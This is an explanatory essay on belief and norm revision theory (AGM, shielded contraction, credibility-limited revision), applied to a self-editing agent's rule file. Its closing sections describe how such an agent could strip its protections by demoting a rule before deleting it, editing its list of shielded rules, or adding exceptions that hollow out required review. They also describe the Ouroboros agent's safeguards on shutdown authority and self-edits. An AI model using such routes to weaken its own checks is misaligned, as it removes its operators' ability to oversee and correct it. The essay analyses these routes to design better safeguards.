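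In Darwiche and Pearl's main example against natural revision, we see an animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer we see that it is red. An expert then tells us that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision, we also stop believing that it is red. Rott, quoted by Booth and Meyer, says that this method treats the second-to-last input "with utter disrespect". Confirmation also has no effect under natural revision. If the agent already believes that A is in force, hearing it again leaves the ranking unchanged, however often this happens.

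An agent that neglects earlier evidence may never reach the truth. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, discuss a problem with three possible worlds, which we can read as three explanations for a series of complaints: only r1 is at fault, only r2 is at fault, or both are. Suppose that both are at fault and that evidence against each keeps arriving in turn. An agent that uses natural revision and initially considers a single fault more plausible will blame r1, then r2, then r1 again, and never conclude that both are at fault. An agent using lexicographic revision reaches that conclusion after one complaint of each kind. If the agent using natural revision instead starts by ranking "both" at least as plausible as either single fault, it cannot identify a single fault when there is only one.

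Natural revision does better in other settings. Baccini and colleagues prove that it can learn the truth from a suitable starting ranking if there are finitely many possibilities and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that something is true. An office agent that hears only complaints, never that a rule worked well, doesn't meet the last condition. Some of their positive results fail when observations can be wrong.

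Lexicographic revision errs in the opposite direction, by giving each new input priority over everything before it. Booth and Meyer describe a visitor to a wildlife park who clearly sees a red creature, too far away to identify. A local says that since it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is obviously not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor keeps the local's generalization because it is more recent than the sighting of red, and concludes that the creature isn't red. Under restrained revision, the visitor sensibly concludes that the creature is red and the local was wrong.

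But restrained revision doesn't always get such cases right. Suppose a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence against John, and then equally persuasive evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision, the detective keeps the original belief and clears John. Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both were involved. The two examples have the same logical structure, so no method based only on structure can give the intuitive answer in both. They differ in how much trust the first belief deserves.

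### Independence

Booth and Meyer, and separately Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher, proposed a postulate that rules out natural revision. Jin and Thielscher call it Independence:

If ¬x ∉ B(S * y), then x ∈ B((S * x) * y).

If learning y alone would not lead the agent to reject x, then an agent that learns x and then y must still believe x. DP4 requires only that the agent not reject x. In terms of the ranking, whenever a world where x is true is at least as plausible as a world where x is false, revising by x must make the first world strictly more plausible than the second. In the bird example, the expert's opinion alone would not have led us to deny that the animal was red, so we must still believe that it is.

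Independence does not require A to stay retracted, because the condition at the start of the postulate is false in this case. Here x is ¬a and y is ¬b. If the agent had learned only ¬b, it would have moved to (a, ¬b) and believed a, which is the negation of x. Restrained revision satisfies Independence and still restores A.

The Independence postulate makes a difference when the original ranking has ties. Suppose the agent ranks (a, b) first, (¬a, b) second, and the two worlds without B tied for last. If the agent learns ¬a and then ¬b, natural revision leaves it with no opinion about A. Restrained revision breaks the tie when the agent learns ¬a, so A stays retracted. Independence therefore preserves the retraction if the agent had no prior view on whether to keep A after giving up B, but not if it thought it should keep A.

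### Is DP2 too strong?

Aravanis and colleagues list published counterexamples to all four postulates, including several to DP2. In a typical one, someone has no idea who went to a party. A reliable source says that Alice and Bob both went, and it later turns out that Alice did not. Most people would go on believing that Bob was there. But "Alice did not go" contradicts "Alice and Bob both went", so under DP2 the earlier report must make no difference, and the person must again have no opinion about Bob.

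The same thing can happen to the agent with rules A and B. Suppose a single memo withdraws both, and the agent then learns from a correction that A is still in force. DP2 requires the agent to end up where the correction alone would have left it, at (a, b), so B comes back too, although the correction was only about A. All three methods give this result.

The agent can avoid this by entering the memo as two edits, ¬a and then ¬b. When it later learns a, all three methods keep B withdrawn. This fits the argument in *When is an Example a Counterexample?* that one supposed counterexample to a postulate of repeated revision comes only from applying the theory in too little detail. Chopra and colleagues connect DP2 with Recovery, and like Recovery it seems right when a source takes back everything it said, but it seems wrong when only part of the message was false. A self-editing agent should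 therefore split a message into the parts that could be false independently, much as it should store one rule per entry, but it has to judge where to split because the postulates don't specify this.

Stalnaker (2009) raises a more basic objection in *Iterated Belief Revision*. Repeated revision requires rules for revising one's own revision rules, and he doubts that much of substance can be said about such rules without representing where information came from. He treats the models of Boutilier and of Darwiche and Pearl as examples of flawed constructions. Friedman and Halpern take a similar view in *Belief Revision: A Critique*. Because natural revision satisfies postulates proposed by people who rejected natural revision, they think it more promising to work out what beliefs and observations are supposed to represent than to look for better postulates. The wildlife park and murder examples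 support these doubts, because the right answer in each depends on where the information came from.

### Raising and lowering a rule

An agent that knows its sources can decide how firmly to accept each edit, and need not use one method for all of them. Spohn's ranking functions, which the previous section described, allow this. Suppose that the four worlds start with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5, where a higher score means less plausible. This gives the same order as before. If the agent accepts ¬a with strength n, the scores become:

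- (¬a, b): 0
- (¬a, ¬b): 3
- (a, b): n
- (a, ¬b): n + 1

When the agent then learns ¬b, the outcome depends on how n + 1 compares with 3. If n is 1, A returns. If n is 2, the agent has no opinion about A. If n is 3 or more, A stays retracted. So the agent could set n to 1 for a colleague's passing remark and to 4 for a written instruction from the data protection officer.

Other operations change a rule's rank without changing what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "improvement", which makes a sentence that the agent does not believe more plausible, perhaps without yet making it a belief. A first complaint about r6 could make "r6 is not in force" more plausible, and a later one could make the agent believe it. In "revision by comparison", the agent accepts a sentence at least as firmly as some reference sentence, without needing numbers. For example, it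 could accept the withdrawal of A at least as firmly as it believes r1.

Such operations can also make two unequally plausible worlds equal, which the three standard methods cannot do. Liberatore proves that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision can build any ranking from a blank start and can reverse any ranking, but can never create a tie between worlds that were ranked apart. If the agent has ranked (a, ¬b) above (¬a, ¬b), it can use these revisions to reverse that order, but no sequence of them will make it neutral between the two worlds. With Spohn's numbers, choosing n = 2 makes the two worlds equal.

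### What the agent has to store

The agent's current rules don't determine what it should do next, because the same rules can go with different rankings. Under all three methods, the ranking does determine this, and the agent need not remember how it arrived at that ranking. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) describes this as a strong "reductionist" principle, under which the beliefs that result from two revisions depend only on how the agent was disposed to respond to single revisions. Daniel Lehmann's alternative assigns a belief set directly to each sequence of observations, so it can distinguish histories that produce the same ranking.

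But a ranking can take a lot of space to store. The office agent's rules mention eight properties, which gives 256 worlds, and a complete table of which world is at least as plausible as which would have at least 32,896 entries. In *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2023) compares such a table with three shorter formats: a list of sentences describing the ranking's levels from top to bottom, a history of natural revisions, and a history of lexicographic revisions. All of them can express every ranking, but the lexicographic history is the most compact, sometimes exponentially so. Eight lexicographic revisions, one for each property, can put all 256 worlds in a strict order, whereas a list of levels or a history of natural revisions would need at least 255 sentences. The agent can therefore store its edits in order and work out the ranking from them when a conflict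 arises.

A history grows with every edit, so the agent also needs to know what it can discard. In *Can we forget how we learned?*, Liberatore (2024) shows that an edit in a lexicographic history becomes redundant once the agent repeats or reverses it. In the example with A and B, the starting order is what an agent with no opinions would have after learning b and then a. The full history is therefore b, a, ¬a, ¬b, but the last two edits alone produce the same final ranking, so the agent can delete the first two. The deletion stays safe whatever the agent learns afterwards.

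Natural revision doesn't allow the same shortcut. If the agent forgot its starting ranking, treated all four worlds as tied and repeated the two retractions, it would end at (¬a, ¬b) instead of (a, ¬b). Whether A was in force would then depend on how much of its log the agent had cleared.

Repeated and reversed edits are easy to spot, but other redundancies are harder to find. Liberatore proves that the oldest lexicographic edit is redundant exactly when it is equivalent to some combination of the later ones using "and", "or" and "not". Checking this is coNP-complete, like exact revision, even for a history of two edits. Redundant here means only that deleting the edit leaves the ranking unchanged. If the officer and then a colleague withdrew A, the second withdrawal makes the first redundant, but an agent that deletes the officer's entry no longer knows that the officer agreed. It would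 need that information if the colleague later admitted to a mistake.

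## Does a theory of belief change apply to rules of conduct?

Rule r2 instructs the office agent to send the weekly report to the auditor. If the agent withholds a report, it has disobeyed r2 but hasn't shown that r2 is false. Belief revision theory, however, treats the agent's rules as statements about what the agent does, so r2 could turn out to be false, like the claim that all European swans are white.

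The difference affects q, the sentence the agent's rules are supposed to stop implying. The rules r1 and r2 imply that no weekly report contains customer data if they describe what the agent always does, but not if they are instructions. A company can order its staff to send the weekly report and forbid them to send customer data without settling what the report will contain. If the report does contain customer data, this contradicts nothing on the list, although the agent cannot obey the whole list. For rules of conduct, we therefore have to ask again what counts as an inconsistency or as new input.

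### Derogation from a legal code

AGM theory grew partly out of this problem. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, considered a legislature that wants to get rid of something its code implies. They distinguish abrogating a regulation, which means striking it out and leaving the rest of the code alone even if the rest still implies it, from derogating it, which means removing enough that what remains no longer implies it. Suppose the agent has also written down r7, which forbids sending out weekly reports that contain customer data, and someone tells it to remove r7. Abrogating r7 changes nothing in practice, because r1 forbids the same thing. To derogate r7, the agent must remove r1 too. Alchourrón and Makinson note that legislators sometimes leave it unclear which they mean, and people who instruct an agent presumably do the same.

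Derogation is an older name for the contraction of a written list, and it raises the same difficulty. It leaves a single remainder only if every group of regulations that implies the unwanted sentence has a member that implies it alone. Otherwise a judge has to choose among remainders. Alchourrón and Makinson suggest ranking the regulations by factors such as who issued them, when, and how specific they are. The judge can build this ranking by comparing two regulations at a time and giving a reason for each comparison, which is easier than choosing between whole versions of the code.

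A ranking of individual regulations can be used to compare sets of them by treating each set as only as secure as its most exposed member, the one ranked lowest. This method can leave a judge unable to choose between sets. Suppose that an agent ranks r6 lowest, r2 next and r1 highest, and must drop either r1 or r2. Both remaining sets contain r6, so neither is more exposed than the other, and the ranking does not decide between them even though r1 outranks r2. An agent could avoid this by comparing only the rules on which the two sets differ.

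Alchourrón and Makinson also discuss regulations that conflict only because of the facts. Together with the facts of a case, one group of regulations implies a verdict and another group implies the opposite. The code is then inconsistent relative to those facts, even if it is consistent by itself. In *On the Concept of Legal Order*, first published in 1976, Alchourrón and Bulygin (2018) say that two norms contradict each other if fulfilling one logically excludes fulfilling the other. By both tests, rules r1 and r2 conflict when the item is a weekly report with customer data, but not when it is an ordinary weekly report.

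When regulations clash in this way, a judge can leave the code as it is and rely on its most secure part. Alchourrón and Makinson call this delivery. A set of regulations determines a verdict if it implies that verdict and every set implying the opposite is strictly more exposed. If r1 and r4 outrank r2 and r3, then r1 determines that the agent withholds the report, and r4 determines that it logs the report. Alchourrón and Makinson prove that, for finite inconsistent codes, delivery and derogating followed by choosing a remainder are equally powerful. An agent with a good ranking can therefore decide what to do with the report without deleting any rules.

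### The Ramsey test

Perhaps the trouble with q comes from the word "if". In classical logic, "if w, then s" is true whenever w is false, which makes it too weak for a rule. Once the agent knows it is holding an invoice, its belief set contains both "if this is the weekly report, the agent sends it" and "if this is the weekly report, the agent does not send it".

Frank Ramsey suggested a stronger reading, which Robert Stalnaker and others developed. On this reading, an agent believes "if a, then b" exactly when it would believe b after revising its beliefs by a:

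(a ⇒ b) ∈ K if and only if b ∈ K * a.

This is the Ramsey test. It fits rules well, since a rule is largely a policy for responding to a fact. Unfortunately, Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that it is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision. An example with three agents, who share the same background beliefs, brings out the conflict:

1. If one belief set includes another, it also includes all the other's conditionals. By the Ramsey test, an agent with the larger set must therefore believe, after any news, everything that an agent with the smaller set would believe after the same news.
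2. The first agent believes that Ann approved a report and has no view about Ben. It learns that at most one of them approved it. By Vacuity it keeps its belief about Ann, so it concludes that Ben did not approve.
3. The second agent believes that Ben approved and has no view about Ann. After the same news it concludes that Ann did not approve.
4. The third agent believes that both approved, so its belief set includes the other two. By step 1 it must now believe that Ben did and did not approve, which violates Consistency.

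Contraction also has trouble with conditionals. Inclusion requires that a contraction add nothing, but giving up a belief can add a conditional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest stops believing that the man next door is totally deaf, and so comes to believe "if I practice the trumpet in the middle of the night, I will keep him awake".

Rott avoids the problem by rejecting the Ramsey test. Levi accepts it as a standard for when a conditional is acceptable, but denies that an acceptable conditional belongs in the belief set. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found an AGM-style operation that theorists generally recognize as adequate for conditionals. Levi's solution seems more natural for an agent that stores its rules in a file, because the rules guide its response to facts and the agent can keep them apart from its beliefs about the facts.

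### Rules as pairs

Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, makes this separation explicit. As Maranhão and colleagues explain, it represents a rule as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the agent ought to bring about when a holds. The first four rules become:

- r1 = (c, ¬s)
- r2 = (w, s)
- r3 = (w, ¬l)
- r4 = (c, l)

An output operation takes a set of rules R and a situation a, and returns what is obligatory in that situation. In the simplest one, called simple-minded output, the agent works out everything that follows from the situation, collects the obligation from every rule whose condition is among those consequences, and then draws the logical consequences of what it has collected. In symbols, out(R, a) = Cn(R(Cn(a))), where Cn gives the logical consequences.

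| What the agent knows about the item | Rules that apply | Output |
|---|---|---|
| It contains customer data | r1, r4 | Do not send it; log it |
| It is the weekly report | r2, r3 | Send it; do not log it |
| It is the weekly report and contains customer data | r1, r2, r3, r4 | A contradiction |
| Nothing | None | Nothing beyond tautologies |

Nothing in the last column is a claim about what weekly reports contain, so q has disappeared. The pair (w ∧ c, ⊥) remains, which means that the rules require something impossible when w and c both hold. This pair replaces q as the thing to remove.

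"New input" now has two meanings. It can be a fact, such as the report containing customer data, which changes the situation but not the rules. It can also be the data protection officer issuing or withdrawing an instruction, which changes the rules. In the earlier account, both were sentences to add to K. An agent that distinguishes the two can recognize a conflict without treating the fact as a reason to edit its file.

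It is less obvious when the list as a whole is inconsistent. Maranhão and colleagues consider requiring consistent output in every possible situation, but this would forbid opposite commands under independent conditions, such as r1 and r2. Requiring consistent output only when the agent knows nothing is too lenient, since it would allow a list that demanded both sending and withholding the weekly report. They settle on an intermediate standard, under which no condition mentioned in a rule may produce a contradiction. The office agent's list meets this standard because neither w nor c produces a contradiction on its own. An agent that used the standard to check its file would therefore get no warning about the report.

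The contradictory output also creates a practical problem. A contradiction implies everything, so for this report the agent would also be obliged to leave its code untested. Makinson and van der Torre handle such cases by requiring the output to be consistent. Several outputs may then be acceptable, and the user has to decide whether to follow one of them or only what they have in common.

### Which postulates still work?

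*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) replaces the sentences of AGM theory with pairs, and Cn with an output operation. Base revision carries over well, and two of Hansson's representation theorems still hold. If the agent contracts its written list by (w ∧ c, ⊥), the kernels are still {r1, r2} and {r3, r4}, and the same nine lists are possible. The earlier results for the written list therefore don't depend on reading the rules as descriptions.

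Contracting everything the rules imply is harder, and the answer depends on which reasoning the output operation allows. Basic output adds reasoning by cases, so if the agent must log items that are in English and items that are not, it must log an item even if it hasn't checked the language. Reusable output adds chains, so if the agent must send an item and must encrypt whatever it sends, it must encrypt the item.

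| Output operation | What it adds | Can Closure, Inclusion, Vacuity, Success and Recovery hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | Nothing | No |
| Basic | Reasoning by cases | Yes |
| Reusable | Chains of rules | No |

Recovery causes the failure. To see why, suppose the agent has only r2 and gives up (w ∧ c, s), so that it no longer has to send weekly reports containing customer data.

1. It must also give up r2, because r2 covers those reports. It can keep narrower rules, such as (w ∧ ¬c, s) for reports without customer data.
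2. The agent then changes its mind and restores (w ∧ c, s). Recovery requires r2 to return.
3. Under simple-minded output, r2 does not return. When the agent has a weekly report that it hasn't opened, it knows neither that the report contains customer data nor that it doesn't. Neither narrow rule applies, whereas r2 would have told it to send the report.
4. Under basic output, the agent reasons that the report either contains customer data or does not, and that it must send it in both cases. So r2 returns.

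Chains do not help, because nothing in the rules tells the agent to put customer data in the report or leave it out.

The theory applies better to revising rules than to contracting them. Boella and colleagues show that the Levi identity still turns a rule contraction into a rule revision that meets all six basic postulates, even if the contraction does not satisfy Recovery. The Harper identity, which derives a contraction from a revision, is not generally available. The two supplementary postulates do not carry over because they concern conjunctions, and input/output logic does not define the conjunction of two rules. Without them, the theory no longer requires an agent's responses to different inputs to fit together.

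### Permissions, exceptions and definitions

An agent's instructions also include permissions. In a chapter of *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (Hilpinen 1981), Alchourrón and Bulygin discuss the view that a norm is an ordinary proposition used to give a command. On this view norms have no logic, but statements about what a code requires do, because they can be true or false. They also suggest that permitting an action has the same effect as derogating the prohibition of it. If so, when the officer tells the office agent that it may send customer data to the auditor, the agent should narrow r1, because merely adding the permission as a new line would put a conflict in its file.

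In *Norm-system revision*, Stolpe (2010) treats a general ban with listed exceptions as a set of norms that contracts when an exception applies. The ban is valid by default, and a smaller set of norms is in force in the excepted cases. Maranhão and colleagues report that Stolpe defines derogation as a partial meet contraction of norms and amendment through the Levi identity, and that each operation can be recovered from the other.

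An agent can use Maranhão's refinement operator to write an exception into the list. The agent first splits r2 into (w ∧ c, s) and (w ∧ ¬c, s), then contracts while protecting the second. It keeps the instruction to send weekly reports when they contain no customer data. This is r2′, which Recovery also preserved on the belief set, but here the agent has chosen the exception deliberately.

Sometimes the agent can change a definition instead of its instructions. Maranhão and colleagues discuss courts that had to decide whether police with a search warrant may read messages stored on a phone. A search warrant covers property, but intercepting communications requires a separate order. A Brazilian court held in 2014 that such messages were communications, and in 2016 that they were stored data and therefore property. Germany's Constitutional Court also treated them as data. The US Supreme Court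 instead made an exception to the power to search.

The office agent has the same options. It could decide that figures without names don't count as customer data, so r1 would no longer apply to the report. That may be sensible, but r4 uses the same term, so the agent would also stop logging such figures. Anyone who checked only whether r1 was still in the file would miss the change. A self-editing agent's definitions therefore need as much protection as the rules that use them.

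### Repeal and annulment

Suppose the agent deletes r2 in June, after sending out twenty weekly reports. If it does so because the company has changed auditors, r2 was a good rule until June and the reports were sent properly. But if it does so because it had copied r2 from another company's manual, it never had authority to send the reports and may have to ask the auditor to delete them. Deleting r2 from the six rules leaves the same list in both cases.

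Lawyers distinguish abrogating a rule from annulling it. As Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo used the terms in 2010, abrogation, or repeal, cancels a rule's future effects but leaves its past effects standing, while annulment cancels both. (Alchourrón and Makinson use "abrogation" in a different sense, which concerns what the rest of the code implies.) AGM theory cannot express this difference because it does not represent time. It describes only the list of rules before and after a change.

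Governatori and Rotolo therefore track both when each rule belongs to the code and when it has effects. These periods can differ. A government may suspend a labour law during a pandemic without repealing it, and a repealed law can still govern events from before its repeal. Similarly, if someone asks the agent in July whether it was right to send a report in May, it has to consult the rules as they stood in May. Their model stores successive versions of the code for this purpose.

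Their model also changes a code without deleting anything. It adds a defeater, a rule that blocks another rule's effects without requiring or permitting anything itself. For example, the agent could leave r2 as it is and add "r2 does not apply to reports with customer data". Another approach keeps both rules and adds a preference for r1 in such cases. Either method can lead to the same conduct as rewriting r2. Alchourrón objected to logics of this kind because they hide that someone has revised a premise. The objection partly applies to an agent's file, where a person reading r2 might not notice a defeater thirty lines below. But deleting or overwriting a rule destroys the history the agent needs to answer questions about May. Keeping dated versions of the file would address both problems.

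### How close are norms to beliefs?

Those who apply AGM theory to norms can point out that the central problem is the same as for beliefs, since logic alone does not determine which rule to give up. *NO Revision and NO Contraction* (Wheeler and Alberti, 2011) treats norms as propositional formulas, in a logic with separate operators for norms and obligations, and constructs operations that satisfy all the AGM postulates. So the failure of Recovery under simple-minded output comes from a particular way of representing rules, and does not prove that the theory cannot apply to norms.

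Maranhão and colleagues list several general criticisms of AGM: it assumes classical logic, which pairs of conditions and obligations do not obey, it has no operation for merging information from several agents, and it relies on logical closure and Recovery. They still consider contraction and revision a good starting point. Some also object that the theory leaves the result of a change undetermined, but Maranhão and colleagues consider this an advantage, since courts disagree about what a code contains after an amendment.

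The opposing view is that priority among norms depends on authority, time and scope, which the postulates don't mention. This is only partly an objection, because Alchourrón and Makinson included all three in their 1981 ranking and an entrenchment ordering can do the same. But authority also affects whether a new rule counts at all. In law, a rule from a higher source prevails even over a newer rule from a lower one, whereas the Success postulate requires revision to accept every new input. If a colleague tells the office agent to email customer lists to an advertising agency, revision by that instruction removes whatever in r1 conflicts with it, however high r1 ranks. A lawyer would say that the colleague's instruction was invalid from the start. The next section considers operations that can reject an input.

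A ranking also doesn't help when no rules conflict but one of them works badly. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour. The limit is meant to help keep every car's time on the road to 35 minutes or less, but a car that obeys it needs at least 40. The limit is consistent with every other rule, but obeying it defeats its purpose. The paper proposes relaxing the limit, which means replacing it with a rule that fewer courses of action would violate. The new limit could be 20, or the old one could apply only in heavy traffic or on the first half of the road. The paper also considers keeping the limit and cutting the fine from 10,000 euros to 5, so that more drivers break it.

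Their analysis is preliminary and includes no experiments, but it fits the Portuguese readers' complaints about r6 better than AGM theory does. The agent could contract by r6 and have no rule about language, or relax r6 to "meeting notes are in English if any of their readers needs English". The agent can use the theory to check that r6 already implies the relaxed rule, so adopting it adds no new demand. But to think of the relaxed rule, the agent has to know that r6 was meant to make the notes readable.

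## May some rules be exempt from retraction, and some inputs refused?

The Success postulate for revision gives the latest input priority over every stored rule, which is why a colleague's instruction to email customer lists to an advertising agency overrode r1 in the previous section. If the data protection officer objects, the agent changes its rules back, and if the colleague writes again, it changes them once more, so its rules depend on who wrote last.

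The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. It requires an agent to accept even a contradictory input, after which the agent believes every sentence in its language. Some consistent claims are also so implausible that an agent may reasonably refuse to believe them whatever happens. Almeida and Casals add the practical reason that real agents receive information of very uneven quality.

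Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2018) point out in *Shielded base contraction* that AGM operations were only ever meant for inputs that the agent has already decided to accept. On that reading Success is harmless, but AGM theory leaves out how the agent makes that decision, which is a large part of the problem for an agent that takes messages from many people.

Theories of non-prioritized belief change include the decision whether to make a requested change. Fermé, Garapa and Reis survey these theories in their 2026 book, *Non-prioritized Belief Change*. According to the bookseller Late Knight Books, it covers revisions that may leave out the new belief and contractions that may keep the sentence they were supposed to remove.

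### How an agent can refuse an input

David Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, is one of the simplest methods. The agent has a set X of potential core beliefs, and its actual core is the part of X that it currently believes, X ∩ K. If an input is consistent with the actual core, the agent revises by it without removing anything from the core. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose the core consists of r1 (don't send customer data outside) and r4 (log customer data). The news p, that this weekly report contains customer data, is consistent with both, so the agent accepts it and gives up r2 and r3. The colleague's instruction amounts to "this item contains customer data and the agent sends it outside", which contradicts r1, so the agent ignores it.

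Credibility-limited revision replaces the core with a set C of credible sentences. The agent revises by p if p is in C and otherwise leaves K unchanged. In *Revising the AGM Postulates*, Fermé (1999) gives the example that we believe a friend who says he is having lunch with his father, but not one who says he is having lunch with King Gustav.

The set C needs some structure. For instance, anything a credible claim implies should also be credible. Subexpansion, one of the supplementary AGM postulates, also has to change. Suppose an agent refuses to believe that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, so its beliefs stay as they were. If it is told that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree from the age of the dinosaurs, Subexpansion requires it to believe at least in the tree. But this agent accepts an input whole or not at all, so it would have to believe in the dinosaur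 too. Fermé avoids this by applying the postulate only when the agent would have accepted the first claim by itself.

Later work describes the limit in terms of plausibility rankings. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) explains that a credibility-limited agent need not rank every possible world, and that it refuses an input that is false in all the worlds it does rank. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), the agent ignores any input that would destabilize its beliefs, which gives up Success to preserve Consistency.

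All these methods accept or reject an input as a whole, which can be dangerous if, for example, the colleague writes, "This weekly report contains customer data, but send it anyway."

| Operation | How the agent decides | Response to the message |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | It accepts every input | It gives up r1 and sends the report |
| Screened revision, with r1 and r4 as the core | The input must be consistent with the core | It ignores the whole message |
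| Credibility-limited revision | The input must be in C | It ignores the whole message, unless C includes it |
| Semi-revision | It adds the input, then restores consistency | It may drop the message, some rules, or both |
| Selective revision | It picks out a part of the input to accept | It can accept the fact and refuse the instruction |

Under screened revision, the agent ignores the warning along with the instruction, so it still believes q, that no weekly report contains customer data. It also still has r2, so it sends the report to the auditor, which violates r1, the rule that the screening was meant to protect.

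Selective revision, due to Fermé and Hansson, avoids this. The agent applies a function f to the input p and then revises by the result, so K ∘ p = K * f(p). Normally f(p) follows from p, so the agent adds nothing to the input. In Fermé's example, a child reports that a dinosaur has broken grandmother's vase, and the parent believes only that the vase is broken. The office agent can likewise accept that the report contains customer data but reject the order to send it. But the theory doesn't specify f, so someone has to decide which parts of a message to believe.

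Semi-revision, described earlier, has no separate step for judging the input. Fermé notes that semi-revision can remove both the input and its negation. After hearing that the report contains customer data, the office agent could drop that claim along with r2 and r3. It would then have no opinion on whether weekly reports can contain customer data, which seems reasonable if it trusts the rules and the messenger equally.

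These methods all ignore who sent an input unless the agent includes the sender in the input itself. The sentence "customer data may go to the auditor" is either in C or not, regardless of whether it comes from the data protection officer or a stranger. To treat the two senders differently, the agent has to store something like "the officer says that customer data may go to the auditor" and judge that sentence.

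### Shielding r1 and r4

Fermé and Hansson's shielded contraction applies the same idea to giving up beliefs. The agent marks some sentences as retractable. It contracts as usual when asked to give up one of these, and leaves its beliefs unchanged when asked to give up any other sentence. Garapa and colleagues extend the method to written lists. They mention its use in databases with integrity constraints that no update may remove and in legal systems where some norms cannot be repealed.

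This definition alone does not protect r1, because it applies only to the sentence the agent is asked to give up. Suppose the officer shields r1 and r4, and the agent then contracts by q. Together, r1 and r4 do not imply q, so q is retractable and an ordinary contraction goes ahead, which could drop r1. Garapa and colleagues therefore add the condition that when the agent contracts by a retractable sentence, what remains must still imply every non-retractable sentence.

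With this condition, the contraction in the example succeeds. The agent cannot remove r1 or r4, so it has to break the two q-kernels, {r1, r2} and {r3, r4}, by removing r2 and r3. Of the nine lists possible without a shield, only {r1, r4, r5, r6} remains, so the agent doesn't need a ranking for this conflict. Garapa and colleagues also prove that if the underlying contraction satisfies Relevance, the shielded one does too, so r5 and r6 are as safe as before.

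### When the shielded rules conflict

Suppose the finance director now insists that the auditor must always receive the weekly report, and has r2 shielded as well. The kernel {r1, r2} then has no rule that the agent may remove. Contraction by q cannot succeed, so under the definition the agent changes nothing, and even the unshielded r3 stays on the list.

Let H be the set of shielded rules. The agent can remove q while keeping all of H if and only if H does not imply q.

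- If H implies q, so does every list that includes H.
- If H does not imply q, the agent can start with H and add other rules from its list one at a time, skipping any that would bring q back. The result is a remainder that includes H.

In terms of kernels, every q-kernel must contain at least one rule without a shield.

The agent therefore shields more sentences than anyone has written down. Garapa and colleagues show that the sentences an agent cannot retract are closed under logical consequence if three natural conditions hold: tautologies are non-retractable, anything implied by a non-retractable sentence is non-retractable, and the conjunction of two non-retractable sentences is non-retractable. Once r1 and r2 are both shielded, so is q, even though neither the officer nor the director has ever considered q.

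The agent must then also refuse the news. Fermé describes a version of the Levi identity for shielded contraction:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p if K ÷ ¬p does not imply ¬p; otherwise K * p = K.

So the agent refuses p exactly when it cannot give up ¬p. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023) study the same connection for written lists in *Levi and Harper identities for non-prioritized belief base change*. With r1 and r2 shielded, the office agent cannot give up q, so it cannot believe that the report in front of it contains customer data.

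If we treat the rules as instructions instead of descriptions, the agent can believe what it sees, but it cannot obey both rules and may have to stop and ask. Either way, someone should check what the shielded rules jointly imply before adding another. Prohibitions are safer than duties here. If every shielded rule only forbids an action in certain cases, the agent can always comply by doing nothing, so the rules can never exclude a kind of item as r1 and r2 do. The conflict arose because the director shielded a duty to send something that r1 might forbid sending.

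### The ranking and the list need protection too

Fermé's entrenchment-based version of shielded contraction drops Maximality, the postulate that only tautologies can rank at the top of the entrenchment ordering. A shielded rule is one that ranks as high as a tautology. This satisfies the condition on r1 and r4, because the agent never gives up a top-ranked rule to save a lower-ranked one.

But it also means that anyone who can change the ranking can remove the protection. The agent could lower r1's rank in one edit and delete r1 in the next. Between the two edits, r1 would still be in the file, so a person checking the file would notice the change only if they also checked the ranking.

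The list of shielded rules has the same weakness. An agent that may edit this list can remove r1 from it and then retract r1. It can also do damage by adding rules, as the finance director did with r2. A rule against editing the list helps only if that rule is itself on the list, since otherwise the agent can retract it first. The definition of "customer data" also needs protection, as the previous section explained.

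In Krister Segerberg's irrevocable revision, which Fermé discusses, every input the agent accepts becomes as firm as a tautology. If the agent accepts that the report contains customer data and the colleague then admits to opening the wrong file, the correction makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent. A self-editing agent should therefore not automatically protect new entries from retraction, however certain they seem when it writes them.

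A shield written only as text in the agent's file depends on the agent following that text. A more reliable method is to have separate software reject edits to shielded rules, and to store the ranking and the list of those rules where the agent can read them but not change them.

### A coding agent with protected principles

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind, a coding agent called *Ouroboros* that rewrites its own prompts, tools and core program. It has a constitution of numbered principles, and it cannot delete or demote principles 0 to 4. These bans shield both the rules and their rank.

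The protected principles include part of the procedure for changing everything else. Principle 0 preserves the operator's authority to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. Principle 3 requires several models to review any change the agent makes to itself. Principle 4 allows the agent to rewrite its code, its prompts and the description of its identity.

Software outside the agent's ordinary tools enforces much of this. It blocks ordinary attempts to write to the constitution before they run, and it loads the whole text for every task, so that no principle disappears because the prompt is too long. For other changes, it records a fingerprint of the proposed edit before and after review and cancels the edit if the two differ. The owner chooses among three modes:

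- "light" blocks all edits to the agent's own code;
- "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent;
- "pro" allows edits to protected files too, subject to review.

A ban on deleting or demoting a rule does not by itself rule out adding an exception to it. An edit that exempted small changes from principle 3 would keep the principle and its number but remove much of the review.

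The longest publicly documented deployment, an agent called Hope, had run for 161 days by August 6, 2026, and had dealt with about 3,600 people and 222,474 public messages. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue, and public messages could not directly trigger an edit to its code. It had made 1,085 commits that modified itself. Reviewers had considered 1,522 attempted self-edits and had recently been blocking 63.5%. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case in which the agent resisted a shutdown by its operator.

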